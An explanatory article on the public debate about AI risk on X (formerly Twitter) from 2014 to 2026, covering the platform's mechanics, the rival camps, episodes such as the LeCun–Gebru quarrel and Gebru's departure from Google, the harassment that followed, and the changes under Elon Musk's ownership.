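# The AI risk debate on X (formerly Twitter): influential accounts, pile-ons and polarization, 2014 to 2026

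## How X works as a place for argument, and who argues there

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social media platform where people post short public messages. Much of the public argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous takes place there, among researchers, employees of AI companies, campaigners, investors, anonymous accounts and, increasingly, government officials. They argue over whether future systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction, how soon such systems might exist, and what governments should do about them. They also argue over whether talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does.

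### Posts, replies and quote posts

Messages on X are called posts. They are public by default, according to X's *New user FAQ*, and anyone may find one by searching for a word in it. Users follow the accounts whose posts they want to see. Longer arguments usually take the form of a thread, in which an author keeps replying to their own previous post. Readers can share one post from a thread without the rest, so others may see a claim in the first post without the caveat in the seventh.

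Replying is a fairly contained way to disagree. According to X's *About replies and mentions*, when two people reply to each other, the exchange appears only in the feeds of relevant people, such as those who follow both. Anyone who opens the original post can read the replies beneath it, but X does not always show them in time order. Their ranking depends partly on whether the original author has answered, whether the reader follows the person replying, and whether the person replying pays for a subscription. In July 2026, X raised the priority of replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Authors can limit who may reply to their posts, even midway through a conversation, and can hide individual replies, although readers can still open the hidden ones.

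A repost shares someone else's post unchanged, and a quote post shares it with a comment on top. Both appear in the feeds of the sharer's followers, according to X's *Repost FAQs*, and many of those followers will never have heard of the original author. Users often quote a post to praise it or add a detail, but the change of audience matters a good deal when they quote it to criticise.

Suppose a researcher tells a few thousand followers, most of them in her own field, that her p(doom), the probability she gives to AI causing a human catastrophe, is 10 percent. Her followers know that such figures are rough guesses, that "doom" can mean extinction or something less severe, and that people often leave out the date. An account with half a million followers who find the whole idea absurd then quotes her with a line of ridicule. Those followers read the ridicule before her remark and see none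 of the earlier conversation. They reply beneath the quote, in a conversation that the original author does not automatically join, according to X's *How to Repost*. Any limit she has set on replies to her own post has no effect there. Some readers will click through and answer her directly. If many accounts attack her within hours or days, the result is a pile-on, whether or not anyone organised it.

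Quoting a public post on X needs no permission. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, users can refuse to let others quote their posts and can remove a post from a quote that makes them uncomfortable, according to Mastodon's *Quote posts*.

### Feeds, view counts and Community Notes

Posts can reach strangers through quote posts and through X's For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with recommended posts from accounts the user does not. The feed orders posts largely by predicted engagement, the chance that the user will like, reply to, repost or linger on them. X's other feed, Following, shows only posts from accounts the user follows.

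For years the Following feed ran in time order. Social Media Today reported that in late 2025 X began ranking it by default with Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, while keeping the time-ordered version as an option. It also reported that the app had begun to open on For You every time, although X's help page still says the app returns users to whichever feed they last had open. The experiments that compare the two feeds predate these changes.

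X shows a view count on most posts, and people in the AI debate often cite it as a measure of reach. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds to the count, including its author and people who don't follow the author. Someone who sees the post on a computer and again on a phone is counted twice. X's developer documentation defines an impression, its technical term for a view, as one appearance of the post on a user's screen. A million views therefore means fewer than a million people, some of whom scrolled past the post or disagreed with it. The count also excludes views of the post embedded in news articles.

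Community Notes are corrections that readers write. Volunteers can attach a note to any post, and X displays it publicly once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Nobody asks the contributors for their politics. An algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they rate notes, as *Community Notes by X* explains. In its basic form the algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

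μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and iᵤ is that user's own generosity. The product fᵤ · fₙ is high when the user and the note fall on the same side of a spectrum that the algorithm finds in the data. That leaves iₙ, the note's appeal once the model has allowed for sides. If iₙ passes a threshold, the note appears. A note that one side loves and the other side hates gets most of its support explained away by the product, and stays hidden.

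Notes have two limits in arguments about AI. The spectrum comes from ratings on every subject, so party politics probably dominates it, and contributors from opposite ends may well agree about AI. Notes also work best on statements that someone can check, such as what a model did in a test, and do little for forecasts.

### The camps

Guides to the debate group its participants differently. Harvard Law School's *AI Triad* (2025), the announcement of a public discussion, listed accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also described three groups. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* listed more, including two rival groups around President Trump. Justen discloses at the start of the guide that the journalism centre where Justen works receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

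**AI safety advocates** hold that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people without knowing how to make it reliably do what people want, and that failure could mean the end of humanity. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio, that time is running out to prevent this. His co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has worked on the problem since about 2001 and is probably the camp's best-known voice on X. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, is another voice in the camp. Opponents call them all "doomers", though their demands range from more research to a complete halt. The term "AI safety" used to cover practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday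 to Utopia*.

Many arguments about this camp turn into arguments about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. It grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Some of its members came to think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should come first, and they gave AI a higher priority. The movement's most influential funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI since 2016, by Justen's figures. But not everyone who worries about AI is an effective altruist. Scribner notes that the AI company Anthropic had deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, but that neither of the siblings who run it, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified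 as an effective altruist.

**AI ethics researchers** study harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers who label data. Leading figures include Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until 2020; Margaret Mitchell, who worked with Gebru on standards for documenting AI models; and Meredith Whittaker. They object to talk of extinction partly because of who benefits from it. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens arguments for regulating them. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the ethics and safety communities as overlapping, though the tone of exchanges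 between them can obscure this. Justen finds that much of the ethics camp has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI based on Bluesky, a rival platform, so X now gives a less complete picture of the camp.

**Accelerationists** see delay as the great danger. They expect AI to cure diseases and solve problems that people have failed to solve. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* summarised their view as a duty to later generations to speed up research. They also suspect that safety rules would entrench the largest companies and give governments a tool of control. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in late 2022 around an anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan brought milder versions to a wider audience. By Justen's account, fewer people use the label now than in 2024, but the movement's hostility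 to regulation passed into what he calls the Tech Right.

A looser group thinks **the technology is overrated**, or at least that its promoters oversell it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have been prominent in this group, and both share many of the ethics researchers' concerns. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton take a more measured position. They think AI is a "normal technology" that will transform society gradually, as electricity did. In May 2025 a Washington advocacy group held a debate between that view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within about two years. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, described the choice as one between the future of human civilisation and the spread of one more major technology.

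**Company staff** belong to several camps. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are among the most visible. Several heads of AI companies argue that AI could be catastrophic but that their own firms should build it anyway, because careful developers at the frontier can do the necessary research and set standards for the rest. Anthropic bases much of its case for building AI on this argument. Some safety advocates accept it, while others call the company hypocritical.

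**Politicians and officials** joined the argument later and do not divide by party. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead on AI, argues for acceleration, as does Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, which used X to attack effective altruism by name in September 2026. Senators Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Josh Hawley, on the right, both opposed a 2025 attempt to penalise states for regulating AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

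### Why the debate has more than two sides

Many exchanges on X will puzzle readers who expect two sides, because allies can quickly become opponents. One explanation comes from *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. It sorts positions into "doomers", "boosters" and "realists", which correspond roughly to safety advocates, accelerationists, and a combined group of ethics researchers and sceptics. It argues that two of the three side against the third on almost every important question.

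The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, shows how this works. Was it a good start? In the discussion beneath the essay, its writer guessed at three answers. The ethics researchers would say yes, since the law was at least a beginning on problems such as invasion of privacy. Accelerationists would say no, because it would stifle innovation. Safety advocates would also say no, on the ground that it dealt with the easier problems and left out the main one. Two camps thus reject the same law for nearly opposite reasons. The essay's account of what each pair has in common makes the pattern easier to follow:

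| Belief | Safety advocates | Ethics researchers and sceptics | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks that its enthusiasts play down | Agree | Agree | Deny |
| Extinction should not be a major worry at present | Deny | Agree | Agree |
| AI is advancing very fast, and human-level AI may be a few years away | Agree | Deny | Agree |

A public debate in 2023 also put people with different views on the same side. Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against them. LeCun thought the technology was enormously promising and its dangers fixable, while Mitchell doubted that it could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and worried about jobs and disinformation. The same thing happens on X when accelerationists and ethics researchers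 both approve of a quote post mocking a safety advocate.

The scheme classifies positions better than it classifies people. One reader of the essay objected that Bengio fears both extinction and the concentration of power, and that the scheme had no place for heads of AI companies such as Altman. The reader argued that Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree on how hard the danger is to prevent. The essay's writer largely conceded the point. The three answers on the AI Act were also one person's guesses, not based on a survey of the camps.

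### Disagreement and dislike

Polarization can mean that people move further apart on an issue, such as whether the law should limit the training of powerful models. It can also mean that they come to dislike and distrust the people on the other side, which political scientists call affective polarization. Survey researchers measure the first kind by asking people what they think the law should be, and the second by asking how warmly they feel towards the opposing group. Researchers who study posts look for a related quality called out-group animosity, which is hostility towards a group the post's author doesn't belong to.

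In the AI debate, the level of hostility does not always match the level of disagreement. *AI 2027* conflicts with the view of AI as a normal technology on nearly everything that matters in the next decade, yet the two sides wrote a joint piece setting out where they agree and differ. Yudkowsky's circle and the circle around Open Philanthropy both expect very powerful AI soon and fear that it will end badly, but Justen reports "open wounds and persistent online attacks" between them.

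A feed could therefore make people angrier at their opponents without changing anyone's opinion of AI, or change opinions without making people angrier. Most research on affective polarization in the United States is about how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. The AI camps cut across those parties, as the Senate vote showed, so findings about partisan hostility may not apply to hostility between accelerationists and safety advocates.

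## 2014 to 2021: the first quarrels about AI on Twitter

People were arguing about AI on Twitter years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and would buy Twitter in 2022, posted one of the first warnings to reach a large audience there. On 3 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Pasick reproduced both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014).

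Neither tweet contained an argument, though the first mentioned a book that did. Users shared and liked the first tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Later that year Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

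### Musk and Zuckerberg, July 2017

The first celebrity dispute about AI risk began outside Twitter. In July 2017 Musk said that he kept "sounding the alarm bell" but that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, then said while taking questions in a live Facebook video that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called the practice "pretty irresponsible". Fortune (2017) noted that he did not single out Musk.

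According to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight*, a Twitter user wrote that Zuckerberg had blasted Musk's warnings and tagged Musk in the tweet. Musk replied on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference, and Fortune took this as his answer to Musk.

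The two men had hardly disagreed about anything specific. Zuckerberg was talking about the next five to ten years (ITPro, *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*) and about benefits such as cars that do not crash, while Musk was talking about machines that might one day escape control. Both could have been right, and a prize for computer vision had little bearing on either claim. But Musk's reply was short and rude. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) opened with "Popcorn, please," and other news outlets also covered the exchange as a fight.

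### LeCun and Gebru, June 2020

Machine-learning researchers used Twitter to share code, publicise papers and criticise one another's work. By 2020 the community website AIhub was publishing selections of their tweets. Its June selection, *AI in tweets* (2020), was about bias in machine learning, prompted by an argument between Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team.

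The quarrel started with PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches among the faces that another AI model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk. Many different faces can match, so PULSE does not recover the original. On 19 June a Twitter user posted a version that anyone could try. The next day another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and posted the result, a white man's face.

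Brad Wyble of Penn State University tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. LeCun answered, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the system had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that everyone would look African if it had learned from photographs taken in Senegal. Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote in a tweet collected in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

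LeCun explained his reasoning over the next day. Older systems, he said, relied on features that engineers designed by hand, and the engineers' choices introduced bias. Newer systems learn their own features from raw data, so the data is the main source of bias. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the system equal numbers of examples from each category during training. PULSE provided evidence for this. Its creators also blamed unbalanced data, and when they trained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a report in an AI newsletter.

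Other researchers objected that people also choose how a system learns and how it uses what it has learned. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, used the same StyleGAN model and the same blurry picture of Obama but started the search from different random points, and he got more faces that were not white. The training data had not changed, so the search method mattered too. (The AI Incident Database holds a copy of the article that reported this.) LeCun's Senegal example, taken literally, supports the same point, because a system that makes everyone look like the largest group in its data exaggerates an imbalance as well as copying it.

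Gebru's objection went beyond algorithms. In a talk at that year's main computer vision conference, she said that many people now accepted the need for diverse datasets, but that their understanding still left out "social and structural problems". After the quarrel, the newsletter's letter to readers, *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, took up the point. It gave the example of a hypothetical lending system built on perfectly unbiased data, which could still do harm depending on what the lender used it for.

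LeCun and Gebru disagreed less on the technical question than their exchange suggested. On 22 June LeCun listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the design of the model, the objective it is trained to meet and the way people deploy it. He said he had never meant that data was the only cause. He was conceding much of what his critics had been saying, but he did so in a 17-tweet thread addressed to Gebru, an expert on the subject. He ended by urging people to discuss such questions in a "non-emotional and rational manner" and not to assume bad intent, and Gebru replied that she had better things to do.

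From then on, third parties argued mostly about manners. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, told LeCun he had lectured Gebru without asking her a single question and had ended by telling a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. LeCun said the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for onlookers who knew less. On Twitter, an explanation meant for thousands of strangers arrived as a reply to one specialist, which made arguing in public difficult. LeCun's defenders said a mob had singled him out. An anonymous account complained that the social justice movement was making it harder to debate ideas, and LeCun endorsed the complaint. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who collected dozens of these tweets for The Gradient, thought LeCun had been defensive and dismissive but did not accuse him of ill will.

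On 25 June LeCun told Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry that "the way I communicated here became the story". She replied that it had become the story because it fitted "a pattern of marginalization". By then the exchange had drawn thousands of likes and comments, and Synced wrote that far too many of those who joined in were just attacking one of the two. On Sunday 28 June LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter. He asked everyone to stop attacking each other, and in particular to stop attacking Gebru.

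PULSE's creators added a section on bias to their paper, along with a "model card", a standard summary of what a model does well and badly. Gebru had helped invent model cards.

### Gebru's departure from Google

That autumn Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that later powered ChatGPT. They called such models "stochastic parrots". Stochastic means governed by chance, and the idea was that a model strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. The paper reported no new experiments. It gathered existing research, mostly on GPT-3 and earlier models, into four warnings:

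- **Cost.** Training uses a lot of energy, and the people likely to suffer first from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. One training procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
- **Data.** Text scraped from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already dominate it. The datasets were also too big for anyone to document properly, so nobody could say quite what was in them.
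- **Research effort.** Success at manipulating language was drawing money and attention away from attempts to build systems that understand it.
- **False meaning.** People readily read intention into fluent text, which makes it useful for deception and makes errors dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gave the paper's example of a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

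In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes two emails she sent on 1 December. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. The other went to an internal list for women in Google's AI research group and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

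The next day Kacholia refused the conditions, accepted what she called Gebru's resignation, and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Kacholia said the email to the internal list was not behaviour that Google expected of a manager. That evening Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a tweet that Information Age reproduced. Gebru had asked for "simple conditions" and planned to discuss them after her holiday.

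Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, sent staff the company's account on 3 December. Platformer published his message in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that Google respected "her decision to resign".

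Both sides agreed that Gebru had set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. She had proposed to leave later, on a date to be settled, but Google ended her employment at once. Whether this was a resignation or a dismissal is partly a matter of wording, but Google chose to make it immediate, and Kacholia's email gave a reason for that unrelated to the paper. Dean's account of the review process was also disputed. Gebru had told colleagues that she notified the company's public relations and policy staff before writing the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher who had criticised LeCun's conduct in June, tweeted that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Academic reviewers later accepted the paper, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues published it as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021).

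Gebru's tweets reached the public before Google's explanation did. Supporters used the hashtag #BelieveBlackWomen, and an open letter published on Medium on 3 December accused Google of "research censorship" and a "retaliatory firing". More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed it within days. By 15 December the totals had passed 2,600 and 4,300, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that a Black woman of "immense talent left Google unhappily", the AI researcher Mark Riedl quoted the line on Twitter and called it "a weird way to say 'fired'". The Next Web (2020) collected this and other scornful replies.

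In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and co-author on the paper. The company said she had taken confidential documents. People inside Google told Simonite that she had been running a script to find her notes on alleged discrimination. Fortune (2021) reported that she too announced her dismissal on Twitter.

### The harassment of Gebru and her supporters

Attention on Twitter brought Gebru enemies as well as signatures of support. From 11 December Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at Bender's university, tweeted about her repeatedly. He insisted that she had resigned, called her supporters "deranged activists" and said she had created a toxic environment at Google, though he had no apparent inside knowledge of the company. In January Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower, opened an account to promote his critique of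 the paper. He tweeted roughly 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about Gebru. Twitter suspended him on 1 February and restored the account eight days later, but he eventually deleted it.

The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* (2021) gives the fullest account of what happened. Anonymous users called Gebru a bitch and told her to "go back to Africa". Others claimed to be her colleagues. One, using the name Bili Franklin, claimed to be a Latinx product manager at Google and posted screenshots from Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, in which someone called Gebru unstable. Domingos shared them as proof of "what people inside Google think". Google told The Verge that it had no employee by that name. The forum comment may still have come from an employee, since Blind checks for a company email address, but it was one anonymous person's opinion.

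Lissack also targeted people who defended her. He reported Bender to her university for research misconduct, told a member of Gebru's old team that she was "next", and emailed the husband of a woman who had been collecting screenshots of his tweets. After a doctoral student tweeted parts of an article by Domingos, Lissack publicised her statements about her own mental illness, which he later called an error. Dean, whom people had tagged in many of the posts, said on 1 March that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want to hear from him, and that neither he nor Google had any connection with Lissack.

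Domingos told Goforth (2021, *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist*) that Gebru had started the dispute and that she and others had defamed and harassed him. Goforth's record of the tweets suggests otherwise, since on the first day he posted many attacks and Gebru commented three times. She later told him to go fuck himself, and he promptly quoted this as an example of how an AI ethicist talks. He recommended this tactic in an article for the magazine Quillette, advising readers to goad opponents into overreaching and to "mock them mercilessly".

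Some of Domingos's critics also overreached. That December, during a separate argument about ethics reviews at a conference, the researcher Anima Anandkumar published a list of people to block, including users who had only liked his tweets. After a backlash she deleted the list, apologised and closed her account.

Most of the abuse is better described as a pile-on than a coordinated campaign, with two persistent people, Domingos and Lissack, at its centre. They met by email and, according to The Verge, collaborated on social media. Gebru suspected that many of the anonymous accounts were sock puppets, false identities created to harass her. Domingos denied running one, and nobody established who did.

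Screenshots kept these quarrels going. The Obama picture started the first quarrel of June 2020, and the Blind comments gave Gebru's critics an apparent inside source. Blocking someone offered little protection. One woman told Goforth that after she blocked Lissack, he emailed her screenshots of her own tweets to show that he was still watching. Large followings let a researcher challenge one of the world's biggest companies within hours, and they brought in thousands of people who had read neither the paper nor the emails. However, these were the disputes that journalists covered, and they are a poor guide to how most researchers treated one another on Twitter.

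AI ethics researchers and safety advocates began to quarrel openly in 2023, but some of the distrust between them is much older. In 2016 Gebru counted six Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote on Facebook afterwards. She was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", and about a technology that would benefit a few people and harm a great many.

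## From October 2022: what Elon Musk's ownership changed

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. ChatGPT appeared about five weeks later and brought many more people into the debate about AI. The timing makes Musk's influence hard to isolate, because changes in that debate over the next year could have come from the new owner, the new technology or both. Researchers have measured some effects that his changes had on Twitter as a whole or on its politics, but claims about how they affected the AI debate are mostly inferred from how the platform works.

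### Ticks, payments and links

Before the purchase, Twitter gave free blue ticks to accounts it had confirmed as authentic and notable, including those of many researchers and journalists. Musk began selling them with a monthly subscription in November 2022, and in April 2023 the company started removing the old ones. Subscribers also get priority in replies, so when a researcher posts the results of a safety test, replies from subscribers who know nothing about the subject may appear above those from specialists who don't pay.

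For a time, buying a tick also raised the score of a user's posts in other people's feeds. X published much of its ranking code in 2023 and a new version in 2025, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compares how the two versions treated subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for readers who followed the author and by 2 for other readers. It also let subscribers' posts reach non-followers without the usual requirement that someone in the reader's network had liked the post or followed its author. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. The model that scores posts still receives the author's verification status, but X did not release the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tick still helps.

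A post with four times the score does not necessarily get four times the readers. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that after the takeover, posts by a list of contentious right-wing accounts drew 70 percent more retweets and 14 percent more likes. For 933 other accounts that bought ticks, the increases were 28 and 4 percent. The contentious accounts made no obvious further gain when tick sales began, so the tick probably did not cause their increase, at least in those first weeks.

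In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly on the grounds that selling the blue tick to anyone misleads people about who is authentic. X has asked a European court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department filed an application supporting X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

X began sharing advertising revenue with popular subscribers in July 2023. At first it paid for advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, and from late 2024 for engagement by other subscribers. Both formulas count angry replies the same as admiring ones, so a writer can earn money by calling AI safety advocates a cult or by predicting that everyone will be dead in two years. This may have made AI posts more extreme, but that is an inference from the incentive. The ranking system already favoured such posts. According to an analysis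 that Bekavac and Mayer cite, documentation released with the 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply.

Links matter in this debate because most of the papers, test reports and long essays are on other sites. In December 2022 Twitter briefly banned links to Mastodon and several other rivals. In 2023 X removed headlines from link previews. A columnist who had quit the platform listed this change among its irritations in Fortune's *Leaving X can be a rewarding experience* (2023). Musk has also told users to put links in a reply instead of the main post.

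*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that in early 2023 the top ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed contained barely half as many links as the top ten in the time-ordered feed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of Musk's policies, and an audit using eight automated accounts had found much the same before his purchase. A feed that favours likes and replies will tend to push links down even without a rule against them, since a reader who leaves to read a paper may not come back to like the tweet. In the AI debate, this probably means that more people see a screenshot or one-line summary of a paper than the paper itself.

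### Moderation, Community Notes and research data

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the company's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The cuts included people who dealt with abuse, so targets of a pile-on could expect less help, though how much less is unclear. The best recent figures come from Britain, where X promised the communications regulator, Ofcom, that it would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and 85 percent of it within 48 hours (News4JAX, 2026). X met its speed targets, but in October Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed such material (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The targets do not cover legal abuse, which makes up most of the abuse in arguments about AI.

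Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts, grew as Twitter's staff shrank. Twitter started it in 2021 as a small American trial called Birdwatch, and Musk extended it to users worldwide in December 2022. Contributors need time to agree on a note, so a false claim about an AI model may have reached most of its readers before a correction appears. For posts about AI, this is an inference from the system's design.

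The end of free data access more directly affected the researchers who might have measured these changes. Until 2023, Twitter let approved academics download millions of tweets a month for free. In February 2023 it announced that free access would end, and it later priced large-scale access beyond what most universities could afford. Even counting how often people discuss a scientific paper became harder, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025). X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research on it. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, this made X the first major platform to sue researchers studying its effects on society. A judge dismissed the case in 2024.

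The European fine was also for denying data to researchers. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Claims that the AI argument on X became nastier or more extreme in the intervening years usually rely on small samples, screenshots or memory.

### Musk's competing interests

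Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month, and announced it in July. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission to benefit humanity. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hobble a competitor.

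In March 2025 xAI bought X. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, and with it X and the chatbot Grok, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), a summary of a Wired article. In October 2026 Musk said that SpaceX's AI unit would change its name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, following President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence", but he gave no date, according to Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026).

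A company that builds AI now owns the place where people argue about whether such companies should slow down. Musk was tweeting about the dangers of AI nine years before he had an AI company of his own to promote, so his fears are not simply a sales tactic. But when he now calls a rival's model unsafe, he is also disparaging a competitor on a platform he controls.

His statements in the late summer of 2026 show how awkward the combination is. In August he explained why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on X, and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*,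 reported this as three chief executives backing a slowdown. Musk's post did not commit his company to anything. A pause among the leaders would also suit a company that is behind, and two American states have said in court that Grok lags its rivals.

X also uses Grok to help run the feed. When X turns on the relevant features, the 2025 code attaches 13 Grok labels to each post, and filters can use some of them to remove posts, for example as spam. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code to contradict that. X has not published Grok's instructions or the definitions of its labels, so outsiders cannot check how it classifies a post that criticises xAI or praises a competitor.

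### Did Musk's own posts get extra reach?

In February 2023 many Twitter users found their feeds full of Musk's tweets. The newsletter Platformer reported that he had been angry when President Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl got more views than his own, and that engineers had responded by multiplying the score of his tweets by 1,000. On 17 February Musk said that the reports were false and that the company was still revising the algorithm.

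Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, checked the episode against Twitter's view counts. They measured how far the views of later tweets departed from a baseline set in the first week of February, using Biden's account for comparison. Between 13 and 16 February, the running average for Musk's tweets reached four standard deviations above the baseline, while Biden's showed no such rise.

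To test whether Musk had simply written more popular tweets that week, the researchers divided each tweet's likes, replies and other responses by its views. Unusually interesting tweets should have drawn responses from a larger share of viewers, which might have led the algorithm to promote them. That share did not change even though far more people saw the tweets, as one would expect if Twitter had pushed them into more feeds. This is good evidence of a boost, but it cannot confirm the figure of 1,000 or show who ordered the change.

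The extra views spread Musk's wording to other platforms. Over the following days, words from his tweets appeared in posts about him 62 percent more often on Facebook and 70 percent more often on Instagram than in the week before. The 10 percent rise on Reddit could have been chance. The boost also annoyed people, and use of the hashtag #BlockElon grew more than tenfold.

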